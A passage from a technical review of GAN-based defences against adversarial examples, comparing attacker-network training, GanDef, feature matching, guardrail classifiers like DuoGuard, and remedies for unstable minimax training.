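| Large generator reading the image | 6.1% | 71.3% | 53.7% |
| FGSM | 57.3% | 47.6% | 72.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.3% | 41.2% | 44.3% |

PGD lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained on PGD attacks by 34 points, while none of the generators lowered it by more than about five, so testing with the generators alone would greatly overstate its robustness. It is unclear from the results whether the generators were too small to represent stronger attacks or whether training failed to find them.

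The last column also shows that joint training did not make the classifier robust even to the type of generator it trained against. A new copy of the large generator, which has the same design as the one used in training, cut accuracy from 91.1% to 53.7%.

Wang and Yu's view that R_G is closer to a black-box attacker's situation is only partly convincing. Once trained, the generator doesn't need the classifier's weights, but it trains with full access to the classifier. A black-box attacker can also run PGD on a surrogate model, which may yield perturbations that no generator of this type would produce. R_G therefore doesn't limit the damage from black-box attacks either.

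Both measures also share a flaw because they use cross-entropy, which can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with ten classes. If one perturbation leaves the correct label at 11% and every other label at 10% or less, the classifier is still right, but its loss is 2.2. If another leaves the correct label at 49% and a wrong one at 51%, the classifier is wrong, but its loss is only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would pick the first perturbation and miss the successful attack. The same can happen to a generator trained on this loss.

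### Changing what the attacker network learns from

If the generator is too weak, one remedy is to give it the gradient again. In *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023) used Wang and Yu's objective and compared four inputs to the generator: the image, the image with noise, the sign of the loss gradient, and that sign together with the image. They also trained the classifier against two generators at once.

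The two versions with gradient input generally produced more robust classifiers. With a larger generator, the gradient-only version kept 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, and 45.3% under 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gradient supplies the initial direction of the attack, so the generator only has to learn to improve on it. On one example image, the generator needed a smaller perturbation than FGSM to change the predicted label, but a larger one than PGD.

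However, accuracy on clean images was lower, at around 70%, compared with 81% for the same classifier under ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues found that the generator's input matters, while Wang and Yu found that it made little difference to the final classifier. Zhao and colleagues present their finding as a departure, but the two are compatible because Wang and Yu hadn't tried gradients as the input.

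*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes a generator that takes an image and its label and outputs the average and spread of the perturbation at each pixel. The classifier then trains on perturbations drawn at random from this distribution, so the same image can appear with different perturbations.

*The Power of Many* (2025) trains the generator and the final classifier separately. The generator first trains against a classifier whose weights are reset at random at the start of every epoch (a pass through the training data), so the generator can't specialise in the flaws of one set of weights. The defender then freezes the generator and uses it to perturb training images for any classifier. This avoids the computation needed for joint training, but the generator can no longer adapt as the new classifier improves.

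### A discriminator that reads the classifier's scores

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, gave the second network a different job. Their classifier C trains on a mixture of clean images and PGD attacks. A discriminator D reads only the classifier's logits z, its raw class scores, and guesses the source s of the image, clean or attacked. The classifier tries to label every image correctly while giving the discriminator nothing to go on:

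$$\min_C\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(z|x)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s|z)\big]$$

The first term represents the ordinary classification loss, which the paper writes in terms of logits because they determine the predicted label. The second term is the discriminator's loss, which the discriminator is trained to lower and the classifier to raise. The constant γ sets the weight of this second term, and with γ = 0 GanDef reduces to ordinary adversarial training on the same mixture.

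Each round of training has two stages:

1. Freeze the classifier and update the discriminator one or more times, each time on a new batch of clean and attacked images.
2. Freeze the discriminator, draw another batch, and update the classifier once.

The idea comes from domain adaptation, which prepares a classifier for data that differ from its training data, such as speech from another source. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a discriminator predicts the source of an input from the classifier's internal features. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so a single pass improves the discriminator and trains the feature extractor to fool it, without alternating stages.

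*TAROT* (2025) applies a related game to attacked images from a new domain. It generates them by running PGD on unlabelled images, using another model's predictions as labels. It trains the classifier and an auxiliary output layer with opposing objectives.

### Testing GanDef's proof

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the solution of their game is a classifier that can defend against adversarial examples. With γ = 1, it runs as follows:

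1. For any fixed classifier, the best discriminator outputs the true probability of each source given the logits. Its loss is then H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the source that remains once the logits are known.
2. The classification loss is at least H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the logits given the image.
3. Knowing the logits can't increase uncertainty about the source, so H(S|Z) ≤ H(S). The objective is therefore at least H(Z|X) − H(S).
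4. The objective reaches this minimum only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and the logits are independent of the source.

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, H(S) is log 2, the loss of a discriminator that guesses at random. At the solution, the logits contain no information about whether an image was attacked. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that perturbations don't affect the logits.

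That last step doesn't follow, because independence only requires that the logits of attacked images, taken together, have the same distribution as those of clean images. The logits of any individual image can still change. Suppose the data are half threes and half sevens, and the classifier labels all the clean images correctly. An attack then gives every three the logits of a clean seven, and every seven the logits of a clean three. Among both the clean and the attacked images, half the logits are still those of a three and half those of a seven, so the discriminator can do no better than chance, even though the classifier gets every attacked image wrong.

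The classification term has to rule out this swap, because it penalises a wrong label on an attacked image. The proof's other condition, that the classifier correctly models the distribution of the logits, is meant to cover this. But the classifier produces the logits itself, so taken literally, the condition doesn't involve the true labels. If it instead means that the classifier labels attacked images correctly, the proof is circular. Under either reading, independence from the source doesn't establish robustness.

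The matching would be more meaningful if the discriminator also received the true label, so that attacked threes had to look like clean threes. Alternatively, the defender could compare each attacked image with its own clean original, as the logit pairing method does.

The proof is also limited to a fixed set of attacked images, so it doesn't cover a new attack on the finished classifier. Because training fluctuated, Liu and colleagues changed the classifier's loss so that it hides the source of attacked images only. They say the proof still holds, but the classifier no longer minimises the objective that the proof analyses.

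The experiments suggest that the discriminator adds little. On CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, GanDef's accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 43.5% for training on the same mixture without a discriminator. Logit pairing reached 43.3%, and training on attacked images alone did best, at 48.3%. On MNIST, GanDef did slightly worse than the same mixture without a discriminator.

Liu and colleagues also tested GanDef-Comb, which keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to flag attacks. They counted flagging an attacked image as a success and flagging a clean one as a failure. On CIFAR-10, using the discriminator raised the score under 20-step PGD from 45.6% to 73.6% but lowered it on clean images from 84.1% to 64.0%. GanDef-Comb beat the other defences overall only when more than 41.7% of the inputs were attacks. Like Cowboy's detector, it works only because training ends before the game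 reaches its solution. Some of the gain may also come from flagging any image, attacked or clean, whose logits don't clearly favour one class.

### Training on random noise instead of attacks

Running PGD takes most of the training time. *ZK-GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) replaces the attacked images with images containing random Gaussian noise, but otherwise keeps the same game and proof. "ZK" stands for "zero knowledge", meaning that training uses no adversarial examples. The discriminator is tiny, with layers of 32, 64, 32 and 1 units.

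Training the defence took 8.75 seconds per epoch on MNIST, compared with 110.85 for adversarial training with PGD, and 71 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 147. Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that train on noisy images and penalise large or differing logits. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing.

The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, but random changes mostly cancel out. In the linear classifier described earlier, noise of this strength would typically shift the score by only 0.14, compared with 2.35 for the attack with a budget of 0.3. Even if the proof were sound, it would only establish that the logits contain no information about random noise, a much weaker property than resistance to a chosen perturbation.

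ZK-GanDef's reported accuracy under PGD is nevertheless high, at 98.7% on MNIST and 54.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.6% and 51.5% for PGD adversarial training. It would be surprising if a classifier trained without attacks were really more robust to PGD than one trained on it.

Some of the figures are also odd. MNIST accuracy was slightly higher under FGSM than on clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 46.3% under the basic iterative method, lower than under PGD, which is usually at least as strong. Liu and colleagues suggest that on MNIST the classifier learned to reduce digits to nearly pure black and white. That would remove some small changes, but it could also flatten the gradients that these attacks follow. The scores may therefore partly reflect gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

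### Combining an attacker network with matched features

Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, combined the two kinds of opponent. A generator makes perturbations from random noise alone, and a distance between clean and attacked features does the work of GanDef's discriminator. The features f(x) are the classifier's internal description of an image just before its last layer. For a batch of n images, the distance is

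$$\mathcal{D}=\min_T\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n T_{ij}\,\|f(x_i)-f(x^{adv}_j)\|_2^2$$

This is an optimal transport distance, the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto another. T_ij is the share of clean image i matched with attacked image j. In each round, the generator changes its weights to increase this distance. The classifier then lowers the sum of the distance and its cross-entropy on the attacked images. The generator never uses labels, and clipping keeps its output within the budget. Baytaş and Deb avoided tanh because it pushed most values to the limits of the budget, which made the perturbations less varied.

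Like GanDef's discriminator, the distance can miss an attack that swaps features between classes. If an attack swaps the features of a three and a seven, the matching with the smallest total distance pairs each attacked image with the clean image of the other digit, and the distance is zero. This defence therefore also needs cross-entropy on the attacked images to keep the classifier's labels correct.

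Baytaş and Deb tested how much each part of the defence contributes. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

| What the generator increases | Distance in the classifier's loss | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | No | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 52.0% | 29.3% |
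| Distance | Yes | 57.5% | 60.5% |

Matching features made a large difference here, while GanDef's discriminator added only about two points. This may be because GanDef already trains on PGD attacks, whereas this generator doesn't take the image as input and is probably a much weaker adversary.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 94.2%, almost the same as with ordinary training. However, accuracy under PGD fell from 65.2% with 10 steps to 48.6% with 100, and accuracy under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack was 27.5%. The 20-step scores in the table therefore overstate the classifier's robustness, and some of the gain from matching features may disappear under longer attacks.

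### Text classifiers trained against a generator

Researchers have recently applied the attacker-network design to guardrail models, which label text going into or out of a large language model as safe or harmful. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained such a classifier, DuoGuard, against a language model that rewrites labelled examples in other languages. Their objective closely resembles Wang and Yu's:

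$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|\tilde{x})\big]-\beta D_{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{ref})$$

The generator p_φ produces a rewritten text x̃, and the classifier p_θ is trained to predict the original label y from it. The last term measures how far the generator has moved from its starting version p_ref. This term limits the generator, as ε limits changes to an image, and β sets how strict the limit is.

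The generator rewrites each example in several ways. The rewrites that the classifier misclassifies are added to its training data, and the classifier is retrained from scratch. The generator then learns to prefer rewrites that fooled the classifier over ones that didn't.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium and that, for a suitable β, the updates converge to it. But like the original GAN proof, theirs doesn't cover training that adjusts network weights. The equilibrium also protects only against this generator under this penalty, which is the same limit that a low R_G has.

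Text poses a further difficulty because rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless, whereas a small enough change to an image doesn't change its true label. The classifier would then be right to call the rewritten request safe, but training would count this as an error. Deng and colleagues try to prevent this by using different instructions for rewriting safe and harmful texts.

DuoGuard's smaller version, with 0.5 billion parameters, beat guardrails of similar size by more than 20% on average and larger ones by about 10% across six benchmarks in four languages. These benchmarks are existing text collections, some of them translated, so the results show better detection of harmful content but don't measure resistance to attacks on DuoGuard itself.

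*CHILLGuard* (2026) uses a similar loop for Chinese, training the classifier in three rounds and the generator between rounds. It sorts the generated texts into four levels of difficulty based on the true label, the classifier's prediction and a quality score.

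## Training the two networks: why it is unstable and what helps

Training a single network means adjusting its weights to reduce one loss, and with small enough steps the loss usually keeps falling. In a minimax game, each update to one network also changes the loss for the other, so there is no single loss to reduce. Training can circle the solution, stall because one network is far ahead of the other, or settle on a generator that produces only a few kinds of image. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists cycling and mode collapse among the limitations of GANs, and describes the usual remedies as practical methods that don't solve the game exactly.

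### Why the two networks circle the solution

The function f(x, y) = xy is about the simplest game that shows the problem. One player changes x to lower f, and the other changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take a step of size h at the same time,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t$$

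Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

With h = 0.1, each step turns the point (x, y) by 5.7 degrees around the solution and increases its distance from the solution by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%. After 500 steps, the point has gone round almost eight times and is 12 times as far away as at the start. Smaller steps slow this spiral but don't reverse it. If the players take turns instead, the point stays on a closed loop and never reaches the solution.

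*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows the same behaviour in a GAN with only two weights. All the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score ψx. When θ is positive, the discriminator learns a negative slope ψ, which gives smaller numbers higher scores and so moves θ towards 0. But the slope keeps getting steeper until θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the cycle starts again on the other side. Even with infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so a lower learning rate can't stop the cycling.

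Image GANs have the same weakness because real images fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel values. If the discriminator's score slopes upwards in a direction that leaves this region, there are no real images there to flatten the slope during training. The generator can then keep drifting away from a distribution it had already matched.

Some games do have a pull towards the solution but need impractically small steps to reach it. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, studied the matrix that describes how both networks' gradients change near the solution. Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix has a real part, which is negative if there is a pull towards the solution, and an imaginary part, which measures rotation. Simultaneous training converges from nearby only if, for every eigenvalue, the step size satisfies

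$$h<\frac{1}{|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|}\cdot\frac{2}{1+(\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda/\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda)^2}$$

With a real part of −0.01, the step size limit is 200 without rotation but falls to 0.02 when the imaginary part is 1. In the second case, halving the distance to the solution takes roughly 14,000 steps even at the best step size, about 0.01.

### Damping the rotation

Mescheder and colleagues (2017) proposed consensus optimisation, which penalises each network for the combined squared size of both networks' gradients, since both gradients are zero at the solution. In one test, the real data formed eight small clusters arranged in a circle. With ordinary training, the generator was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps, but with consensus optimisation it converged smoothly to all eight. On CIFAR-10, both losses fluctuated strongly with ordinary training and stayed almost constant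 with consensus optimisation.

Wang and Yu adapted this idea for their defence, in which a classifier with weights θ trains against an attacker network with weights φ. They penalised only the classifier. If F is the shared objective, the classifier lowers

$$F(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\|^2$$

The gradient in the penalty measures how quickly the attacker network could raise the loss by changing its weights. The penalty therefore trains the classifier to lower its loss in a way that the attacker network cannot easily reverse. Computing the penalty's effect exactly requires second derivatives. Wang and Yu found it faster to approximate them by comparing the classifier's gradient before and after moving the attacker network a tenth of a normal step.

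In the game xy, the slope for the maximising player is x, so the penalty adds γx²/2 to the minimising player's objective. With h = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √0.96 on average, leaving about 13% of the starting distance after 100 steps.

Wang and Yu used a much weaker penalty, with γ = 0.01. In the game xy with simultaneous steps of 0.1, this would be too weak to stop the spiral, because γ has to be larger than the step size h. If the players take turns, as the two networks did in the defence, any positive γ shrinks the distance, but with γ = 0.01 it takes about 4,100 steps to reach 0.13. These numbers don't apply to real networks, which have different slopes, but they show that the penalty strength, step size and order of updates have to be chosen together.

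### When one network gets too far ahead

In the original GAN game, the generator gets the smallest gradient, and so the least guidance, when its images are worst. The discriminator computes a raw score, or logit, a, and converts it to a probability D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) that the image is real. The generator is trained to lower log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to a is −D. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.001 probability of being real, the gradient at the logit has size 0.001.

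Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this in 2014 and suggested that the generator should lower −log D instead. The slope is then −(1 − D), or −0.999 in the same example. The solution of the game stays the same, but the two networks no longer share one objective. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, the only motivation for the change is to give the losing network a strong gradient.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) measured how fast the generator's gradient vanishes under the original loss. With the generator held fixed and a discriminator trained from scratch, the gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude in the best case after 4,000 discriminator steps. The gradient shrinks because real and generated images can lie in different thin regions of image space, which lets a discriminator separate them perfectly. Its output is then flat almost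 everywhere. The alternative loss avoids the vanishing gradient, but the paper argues that it makes the generator's updates very unstable as the discriminator improves.

An attacker network has the same problem when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability p of 0.999. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the correct label's logit for several losses an attacker could minimize.

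| Attacker's loss | Gradient size | At p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| p, as in Lee and colleagues' generator | p(1 − p) | 0.001 |
| log p, as in Wang and Yu's generator | 1 − p | 0.001 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.999 |
| Correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack | 1 | 1 |

Neither defence used either of the last two losses. Wang and Yu instead gave the attacker network more steps. This is less of a problem than giving a GAN's discriminator more steps, which can leave the generator with too little gradient to learn from. The classifier in their game lowers cross-entropy, so it still gets a strong gradient on images it gets wrong.

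In Lee and colleagues' method, a confident classifier can also cause the generator's perturbations to shrink towards zero. The gradient for fooling the classifier is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5, while the penalty on perturbation size doesn't weaken, so the penalty can outweigh it. Optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients but can't correct this, because they don't change the balance between the two terms.

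### Mode collapse and what it does to a purifier

A mode is a distinct kind of data, such as one style of handwritten seven. In mode collapse, the generator turns many values of z into nearly the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can happen if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator. In mode dropping, a milder form, the generator leaves out some modes but reproduces the rest.

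Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trace the problem to the discriminator judging real and generated images separately. If a single boundary separates the real images from the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, without covering the rest of the data. They tested for this with StackedMNIST, where each image combines three digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. A convolutional GAN from 2015 produced only 99 of them, while a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, the type used in Defense-GAN, produced 959.

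A missing mode reduces the variety of an image generator's output, but in a purifier like Defense-GAN it also causes errors, even without an attack. Suppose the generator cannot produce a seven with a bar across the stem. The search for the nearest generated image may return a two, which the classifier then labels instead. More search steps or restarts can't help, because no value of z produces the right image. The reconstruction error will also be large, so the detector may reject a clean image as an attack. If a generator missed 41 of 1,000 equally common modes, about 4% of clean images would have no proper match.

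Purifiers that clean an image in one pass have some protection against complete collapse. APE-GAN's loss, for example, compares each output with its clean original, so a generator that returned the same image every time would have a high pixel error.

An attacker network can also collapse, producing nearly the same perturbation for every image. The classifier may then learn to resist only that pattern, and the attacker then switches to another. The classifier's loss could stay low for long periods even though its robustness has barely improved.

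Common measures of image quality don't always reveal missing modes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares summary statistics of real and generated images, and a lower value is better. Recall estimates how much of the real data the generator covers. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than Huang and colleagues' model (1.85 against 1.96) but clearly lower recall (0.47 against 0.57). Recall is probably more useful than FID for choosing a purifier's generator, though how well the classifier recognises reconstructed clean images is a more direct test.

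### What the losses should read at the solution

At the solution of the original game, the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. Its cross-entropy is then log 2, or about 0.693 per example, and the game's value is −log 4, or about −1.386.

For a discriminator that is the best possible response to the current generator, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the value is

$$-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

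JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and log 2 when they don't overlap. A value of −1.0 would therefore mean a divergence of about 0.19, and a value near 0 would mean that the discriminator can separate the two sources almost perfectly.

In practice, the discriminator is never exactly optimal, so these readings are easy to misinterpret. A discriminator that has learned nothing also has a loss of 0.693, and one that circles the solution can pass through that value repeatedly. A loss near zero is a more useful warning, because it means the discriminator easily tells real samples from generated ones and the original generator loss has almost no gradient. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* also cautions that the discriminator's loss may indicate little about how good the images look.

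GanDef's discriminator has the same target, but its loss can reach 0.693 even when the classifier gets every attacked image wrong, as in the earlier example with swapped threes and sevens.

When a classifier is trained against an attacker network, its loss has no target value known in advance, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how hard the images are and how strong attacks within the budget can be. A low loss can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attacker network is weak. To tell the two apart, the defender can pause training, freeze the classifier and attack it with PGD or a newly trained generator. Wang and Yu used a fresh generator in the test described earlier and found a weakness that joint training had left.

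### Wasserstein losses with a gradient penalty

In the Wasserstein GAN that Samangouei and colleagues used for Defense-GAN, the discriminator is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. It could widen this gap forever by scaling up all its scores, so a Lipschitz constraint keeps the difference between any two images' scores from exceeding the distance between the images.

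If every real image sat at one point and every generated image at another point 2 units away, the largest allowed gap would be 2. Halving the distance would halve the gap, so the generator would be rewarded for moving its images closer. In the original game, a perfect discriminator gives the same value at both distances.

Neural networks don't obey the constraint automatically. The first Wasserstein GAN limited each of the discriminator's weights to a fixed interval. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes a penalty on the discriminator's gradient as the more effective alternative. The version given in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) is

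$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big(\|\nabla_{\tilde{x}}D(\tilde{x})\|_2-1\big)^2$$

Each x̃ lies at a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated image. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0 for a slope of 1, 40 for a slope of 3 and 10 for a slope of 0. It therefore discourages both steep slopes and the flat regions that leave the generator without a gradient. The constraint is soft because it controls the slope only at the sampled points. It also slows training because the computer has to differentiate a gradient.

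A slope of 1 is useful while the generator is far from the data, but it causes problems at the solution. In the one-dimensional GAN, a generator that follows a slope of 1 with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.1 each time, however close it is to the target, so it jumps back and forth across it. Mescheder and colleagues proved in 2018 that Wasserstein GANs don't generally converge in this example if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. They found that the version with the gradient penalty doesn't converge either, but acknowledge that it works well in practice. The gradient penalty was therefore a reasonable choice for Defense-GAN in 2018, but it doesn't guarantee a good generator.

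### Penalties that let the discriminator go flat

Mescheder and colleagues proposed penalising any slope at all:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

R₁ applies to real images and R₂ to generated ones. Once the generator matches the data, these penalties push the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image toward zero, so it stops changing the generator. In the two-weight GAN, setting γ to 1 removes the rotation near the solution.

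Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, the steps are small enough, and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. They obtained a similar result in the two-weight GAN by adding random noise to the images given to the discriminator. In experiments with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and with large face photographs, training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but remained stable with R₁.

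The condition about starting close matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues trained a small network on StackedMNIST with R₁ alone, and training diverged early. Varying γ from 0.1 to 100 in one test didn't help. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, where R₁ doesn't apply. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so controlling the slope around real images has little effect on the slope around generated ones.

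Adding R₂ made training stable. To recover the missing modes, Huang and colleagues also changed the loss so that the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big],\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$$

A relativistic loss compares each generated image with particular real images, so moving all the generated images across one boundary no longer works.

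| Loss on StackedMNIST | Penalties | Modes found, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss | R₁ | Training diverged |
| Relativistic loss | R₁ | Training diverged |
| Original GAN loss | R₁ and R₂ | 693 |
| Relativistic loss | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 |

Training with both penalties was stable even when the generator missed 307 modes, so the penalties and the relativistic loss solve different problems. Huang and colleagues built an image generator, R3GAN, on the relativistic loss, and it did better than StyleGAN2, an older and more complicated GAN, on face photographs and CIFAR-10. They warn that momentum, normalisation layers or a high learning rate often made training fail in their stripped-down network. Wang and Yu trained both their networks on MNIST and SVHN with a momentum of 0.9, so this advice may be worth testing in defences too.

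R3GAN is not an obvious replacement for the generator in Defense-GAN. Huang and colleagues say that it lacks features that make it easy to find the z that produces a given image, which Defense-GAN has to do for every input. R3GAN's better coverage should help the purifier, but the harder search for z could cancel the benefit. Huang and colleagues also hadn't tested R3GAN on ImageNet images larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

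The recipe still needs some tuning in other applications. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) used the relativistic loss with both penalties for a GAN that predicts a system's future states. After trying several settings, the researchers chose to lower the penalty weights from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. *Image Generation Models* (2026) also recommends noise or penalties that favour a slope of zero, but describes the resulting convergence as local.

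### What happened when researchers trained the defences

Liu and colleagues reported that GanDef's training was unstable. On MNIST, they compared it with three adversarial training methods that have no discriminator, measuring accuracy on clean test images after each epoch. All four methods exceeded 95%, but GanDef's accuracy fluctuated much more than the others'.

One paper attributes the instability to the loss term that rewards the classifier for hiding whether an image was clean or attacked. The term originally applied to every image. When it was restricted to attacked images, training became much more stable, and accuracy rose on clean images and under several white-box attacks.

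A likely reason is that the original version moved both groups of logits at once. The classifier could make clean images look attacked while making attacked images look clean, so the two groups could swap positions without becoming more alike. With the restricted penalty, the clean logits mostly stay where the classification loss puts them, and only the attacked ones have to move. A GAN works the same way, since its generator can't change the real images. But the change also weakens the penalty overall, and the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller penalty on all images would have worked as well.

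Wang and Yu took five generator steps per batch to address a different problem. With only one step, the generator could seem unable to improve during training, even though more gradient steps would have made it stronger. Repeating the batch let the generator learn perturbations that worked on those particular images before the classifier changed.

Wang and Yu concluded that step sizes and the number of updates seemed to matter more than the generator's architecture. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. The four generators described earlier cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to between 6% and 45%, but after joint training with the same four types of generator, the classifiers' accuracy under PGD varied much less, from 33.4% to 37.7%. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the classifier scored 44.3% against a generator that also took the image as input. The gap between this result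 and the other four is larger than any gap among those four, so something about the training other than the generator's input probably explains it. Wang and Yu didn't vary the step sizes in a controlled comparison, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Lee and colleagues used learning rates of 10⁻³ for the classifier and 10⁻⁶ for the generator, with one step each. With the Adam optimiser, each step typically changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, so 10,000 steps would change a generator weight by around 0.01 at most. A generator that slow is unlikely to oscillate, but it may also adapt too slowly as the classifier changes. They also had to search carefully for c_g, the weight on the size of the perturbation. If the classifier's loss falls quickly, a defender should check that the generator is still producing perturbations.

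Purifiers avoid some of these problems because GAN training ends before anyone uses the defence, and the defender can discard a bad generator and train another. But Samangouei and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN lowers Defense-GAN's accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The weak CIFAR-10 generator described earlier is an example.

### Attacking the discriminator during training

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) uses adversarial attacks to improve GAN training. Its discriminator has two outputs, one that separates real from generated images and one that predicts the class. Before each discriminator update, PGD perturbs the real images to mislead the discriminator. The generator trains as usual. Afterwards, a round of fine-tuning on attacked real and generated images turns the discriminator into a robust classifier.

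Liu and Hsieh argue that a generator can exploit a fragile discriminator just as an attacker exploits a fragile classifier. If a tiny change to a generated image flips the discriminator's verdict from "generated" to "real", the generator can win without drawing better images. If L_D and L_G are the steepest slopes of the discriminator and generator, and w is the generator's weights, then changing the discriminator's output from 0 to 1 requires

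$$\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|\ge\frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

A robust discriminator has a small L_D, so the generator has to change more to fool it. Liu and Hsieh conclude that training will be faster. The inequality supports only part of that conclusion, because it covers how far the weights must move but not whether they move in a useful direction.

The experiments are more persuasive. On 143 ImageNet classes, Liu and Hsieh compared training with and without the attacks and measured image quality with the inception score, which rewards varied images that a classifier can recognise. Attacking the discriminator made training three to seven times faster and improved the final scores. Their model overtook SN-GAN, a strong GAN of the time, after 25 epochs at 64 pixels and 50 at 128 pixels. They also stopped training the discriminator to classify generated images, because poor ones gave it misleading gradients,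 and this improved the results further.

The trained classifier was more robust than one with the same architecture trained by ordinary adversarial training. The perturbation budgets below are ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data and attack | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 0.02 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 0.04 | 23.6% | 30.3% |
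| ImageNet subset, clean | 20.1% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet subset, PGD with ε = 0.015 | 8.3% | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate on clean images, so Rob-GAN's higher accuracy under attack reflects better robustness. On the ImageNet subset, each classifier keeps about 42% of its clean accuracy under attack, so Rob-GAN's advantage there comes mainly from its higher clean accuracy. Liu and Hsieh attribute the gains to the generator's extra training images, which they say reduce the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. They used only PGD for these comparisons and assumed that other gradient attacks would give the same result.

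### Which remedies have been tried in a defence

Most of the evidence on stabilising GANs comes from image generation. The table shows which of the 2017 to 2019 defences described above used each remedy.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Used in a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the opponent's gradient | Rotation | Wang and Yu, for the classifier only |
| Extra steps for the weaker network | One network far ahead | Wang and Yu |
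| Generator loss with −log D | Vanishing gradients | APE-GAN |
| Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty | Vanishing gradients | Defense-GAN |
| Hiding the source of attacked images only | Fluctuating accuracy | GanDef |
| Attacks on the discriminator's real images | Slow convergence | Rob-GAN |
| R₁ and R₂ penalties | Rotation and divergence | None |
| Relativistic loss | Missing modes | None |

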